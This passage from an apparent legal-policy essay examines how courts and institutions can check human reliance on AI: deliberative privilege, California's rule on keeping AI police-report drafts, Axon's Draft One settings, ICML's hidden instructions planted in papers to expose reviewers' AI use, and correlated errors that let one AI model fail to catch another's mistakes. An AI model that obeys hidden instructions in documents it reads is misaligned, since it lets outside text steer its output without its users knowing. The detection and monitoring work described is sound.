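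The Court later recognised an exception in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). It said that where an official has made formal findings, a challenger may ask about his thinking only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Reyes would therefore need good evidence that her referee had neglected the file before a court would let her question the referee about it. A chatbot's phrase in the ruling might be enough, but a missing phone record probably would not.

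Judges have their own privilege against disclosing how they reach decisions. In 2012 a commission investigating a Massachusetts judge for alleged bias demanded his notes and testimony about how he had reached his decisions. The state's highest court refused, holding that the privilege absolutely protects a judge's reasoning and his confidential discussions with colleagues and staff, even in a disciplinary inquiry. It does not protect outside influences on him or events outside his deliberations.

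It is unclear whether the Massachusetts privilege covers a judge's conversation with a chatbot. The privilege covers a judge's private notes but not private conversations with outsiders, and a chatbot conversation resembles both. A court might allow questions about when a judge opened a file, because that looks more like an ordinary event than a thought.

Arbitrators' deliberations are also usually secret, and French law says so expressly. The English case *P v Q* (2017) shows how this can block a complaint about delegation. An arbitrator wrote an email asking his tribunal's secretary for a reaction to a letter from one party, but sent it to a law firm in the case by mistake. A party then alleged that the arbitrators had left too much work to the secretary, and asked to see their communications with him. The High Court refused to order disclosure or remove the arbitrators. A party who suspects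 that an arbitrator relied on a chatbot would face a similar obstacle.

There are good reasons for this secrecy. Without it, judges who expected hostile questions about their deliberations might stop testing doubtful ideas on their clerks, and every losing party would have a reason to summon the judge. These reasons apply strongly to questions about what a judge thought of the evidence, but much less to questions about whether she opened it.

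### Disclosure, drafts and logs

If nobody can question the overseer afterwards, the evidence must come from records made at the time. California's *Penal Code section 13663* now requires such records for police reports. A police agency must have a policy requiring every report written partly or wholly with AI to say so and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

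Legislation seems to have changed which records of AI use can be kept. In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF reported that Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting police reports from body-camera audio, was designed not to keep first drafts. Axon has since added an option to keep them, which its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) says is meant to support new legislation. The option is off unless an agency turns it on, and it saves only the original draft, not the officer's later edits.

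The software's first draft is most useful to a defence lawyer when an error survives into the signed report. If a man says on the recording that he did not hit anyone, but both the draft and the report say he admitted hitting someone, the lawyer can show that the software introduced the mistake and the officer missed it. If the draft was accurate, an unchanged report doesn't show whether the officer checked it, because a careful officer would also have left it unchanged.

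Draft One also has optional settings meant to make officers read its drafts. One requires them to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words, and moving words around counts as a change. An officer with a good draft would have to alter correct sentences. This requirement resembles the bonus for solving images in *When Thinking Pays Off*, which led many people to perform the step without doing the work.

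Another setting plants errors in the draft and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Axon's examples include a sentence about a spy network made up of "highly trained squirrels". An officer could find that by skimming, without comparing the draft with the recording. A wrong street name would test him better, but the software would have to correct any error he missed, since the report may become evidence.

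The guide describes a default setting that makes drafts harder to check. When an agency creates a new user role, its members can generate drafts from the transcript but cannot watch the video until an administrator allows it. Until then, they could compare the draft with their own memory and with the transcript, which may contain mistakes.

Rules that rely only on a statement from the user are weaker, because a false statement may make it easier to punish someone after an error is found but does little to help anyone find it. According to EFF, Utah requires police reports written with AI to include a notice and a certification that the officer checked them, but only California's law also requires police to keep the first draft. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a court filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

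Automatic logs are better evidence, though they can prove neglect more easily than care. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim is too short for a careful review, but a file that was open for longer may still have gone unread. A log would at least show when a referee signed without opening anything, and faking one takes some of the time that skipping the work would save.

Courts could keep logs while preserving the secrecy of deliberations if they recorded only which documents a judge opened and when, and kept the log sealed. A reviewing court could inspect the log privately if a challenger pointed to a factual error that anyone could verify. That would help Reyes, who can point to the phone record, without letting every losing party search the judge's computer.

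### Hidden markers

An institution can also mark the documents it hands out so that AI systems leave a trace. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2026 with the papers it sent to reviewers, some of whom had agreed not to use AI at all. The organisers added an instruction to each paper, invisible to human readers, telling any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

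The markers exposed AI use in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had promised not to use it. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having their own submissions considered.

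This is much stronger evidence than a detector's verdict on style, and the penalty fell on the people who broke the rule. But the evidence shows only that they used AI. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews, and they expected to catch mainly people who gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted in the answer.

The method was public for almost the whole review period, yet it still caught hundreds of reviewers. They may not have heard of it or may have thought the risk was small. Nobody can tell how many others it deterred, because every reviewer faced the same markers. A conference could measure this by warning a random half of its reviewers that it checks for AI use and comparing the two halves. That would be a rare direct test of how people respond to a higher chance of detection.

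Courts could use markers to enforce a ban on AI, for example by putting them in the case files they give to clerks. Where AI use is allowed, a marker would mostly identify people who had followed the rules. A litigant who hid instructions in a filing to catch the judge using AI would be tampering with the decision, so only the court could run such a test.

### Reviewers who use similar AI

An appeal can catch an error only if the reviewer notices what the overseer missed, which is less likely if both rely on similar AI systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 AI models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often,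 and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Asking a second model was therefore much less useful than asking a second person of the same ability.

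*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports the test most similar to appellate review. Pairs of models judged whether claims were true, and 13.3 percent of the false claims were accepted by both models. When two models agree, nothing alerts a human to the error. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced the figure to 9.1 percent, but only because that method was more accurate, and the remaining errors overlapped just as much.

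When the drafting and reviewing tools tend to miss the same errors, the threat to the overseer also weakens. Suppose a court's AI tool would catch 80 percent of the errors that reach it if its mistakes were unrelated to the drafting tool's, but catches only 40 percent because the tools are similar. The referee's chance of being found out halves, and so does her effort in the earlier worked example.

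Better models may still mean that fewer people get a wrong decision. If a drafting tool's error rate falls from 20 to 2 percent, while the share of its errors that a second tool misses rises from 40 to 80 percent, uncaught errors fall from 8 to 1.6 percent of drafts. But the second tool then catches an error in only 0.4 percent of drafts, down from 12 percent, so an overseer who counted on it not to flag a draft would face almost no risk from it.

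Kim and colleagues found that an AI model used to grade other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If Nevada used such a model to test its drafting tool against the 90 percent bar, the tool could pass even if its true accuracy were below 90 percent.

Reviewers could reduce the overlap by giving their software a different task. A court could have it list the evidence in the file before it sees the decision, rather than ask it whether the decision looks sound. The court could then compare the list with the decision. A tool that had skipped the same page would still miss the phone record, but Reyes would notice the omission because she remembers making the call. However, if she gives a chatbot only the written decision and asks whether to appeal, the reply may be that courts seldom overturn findings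 of fact.
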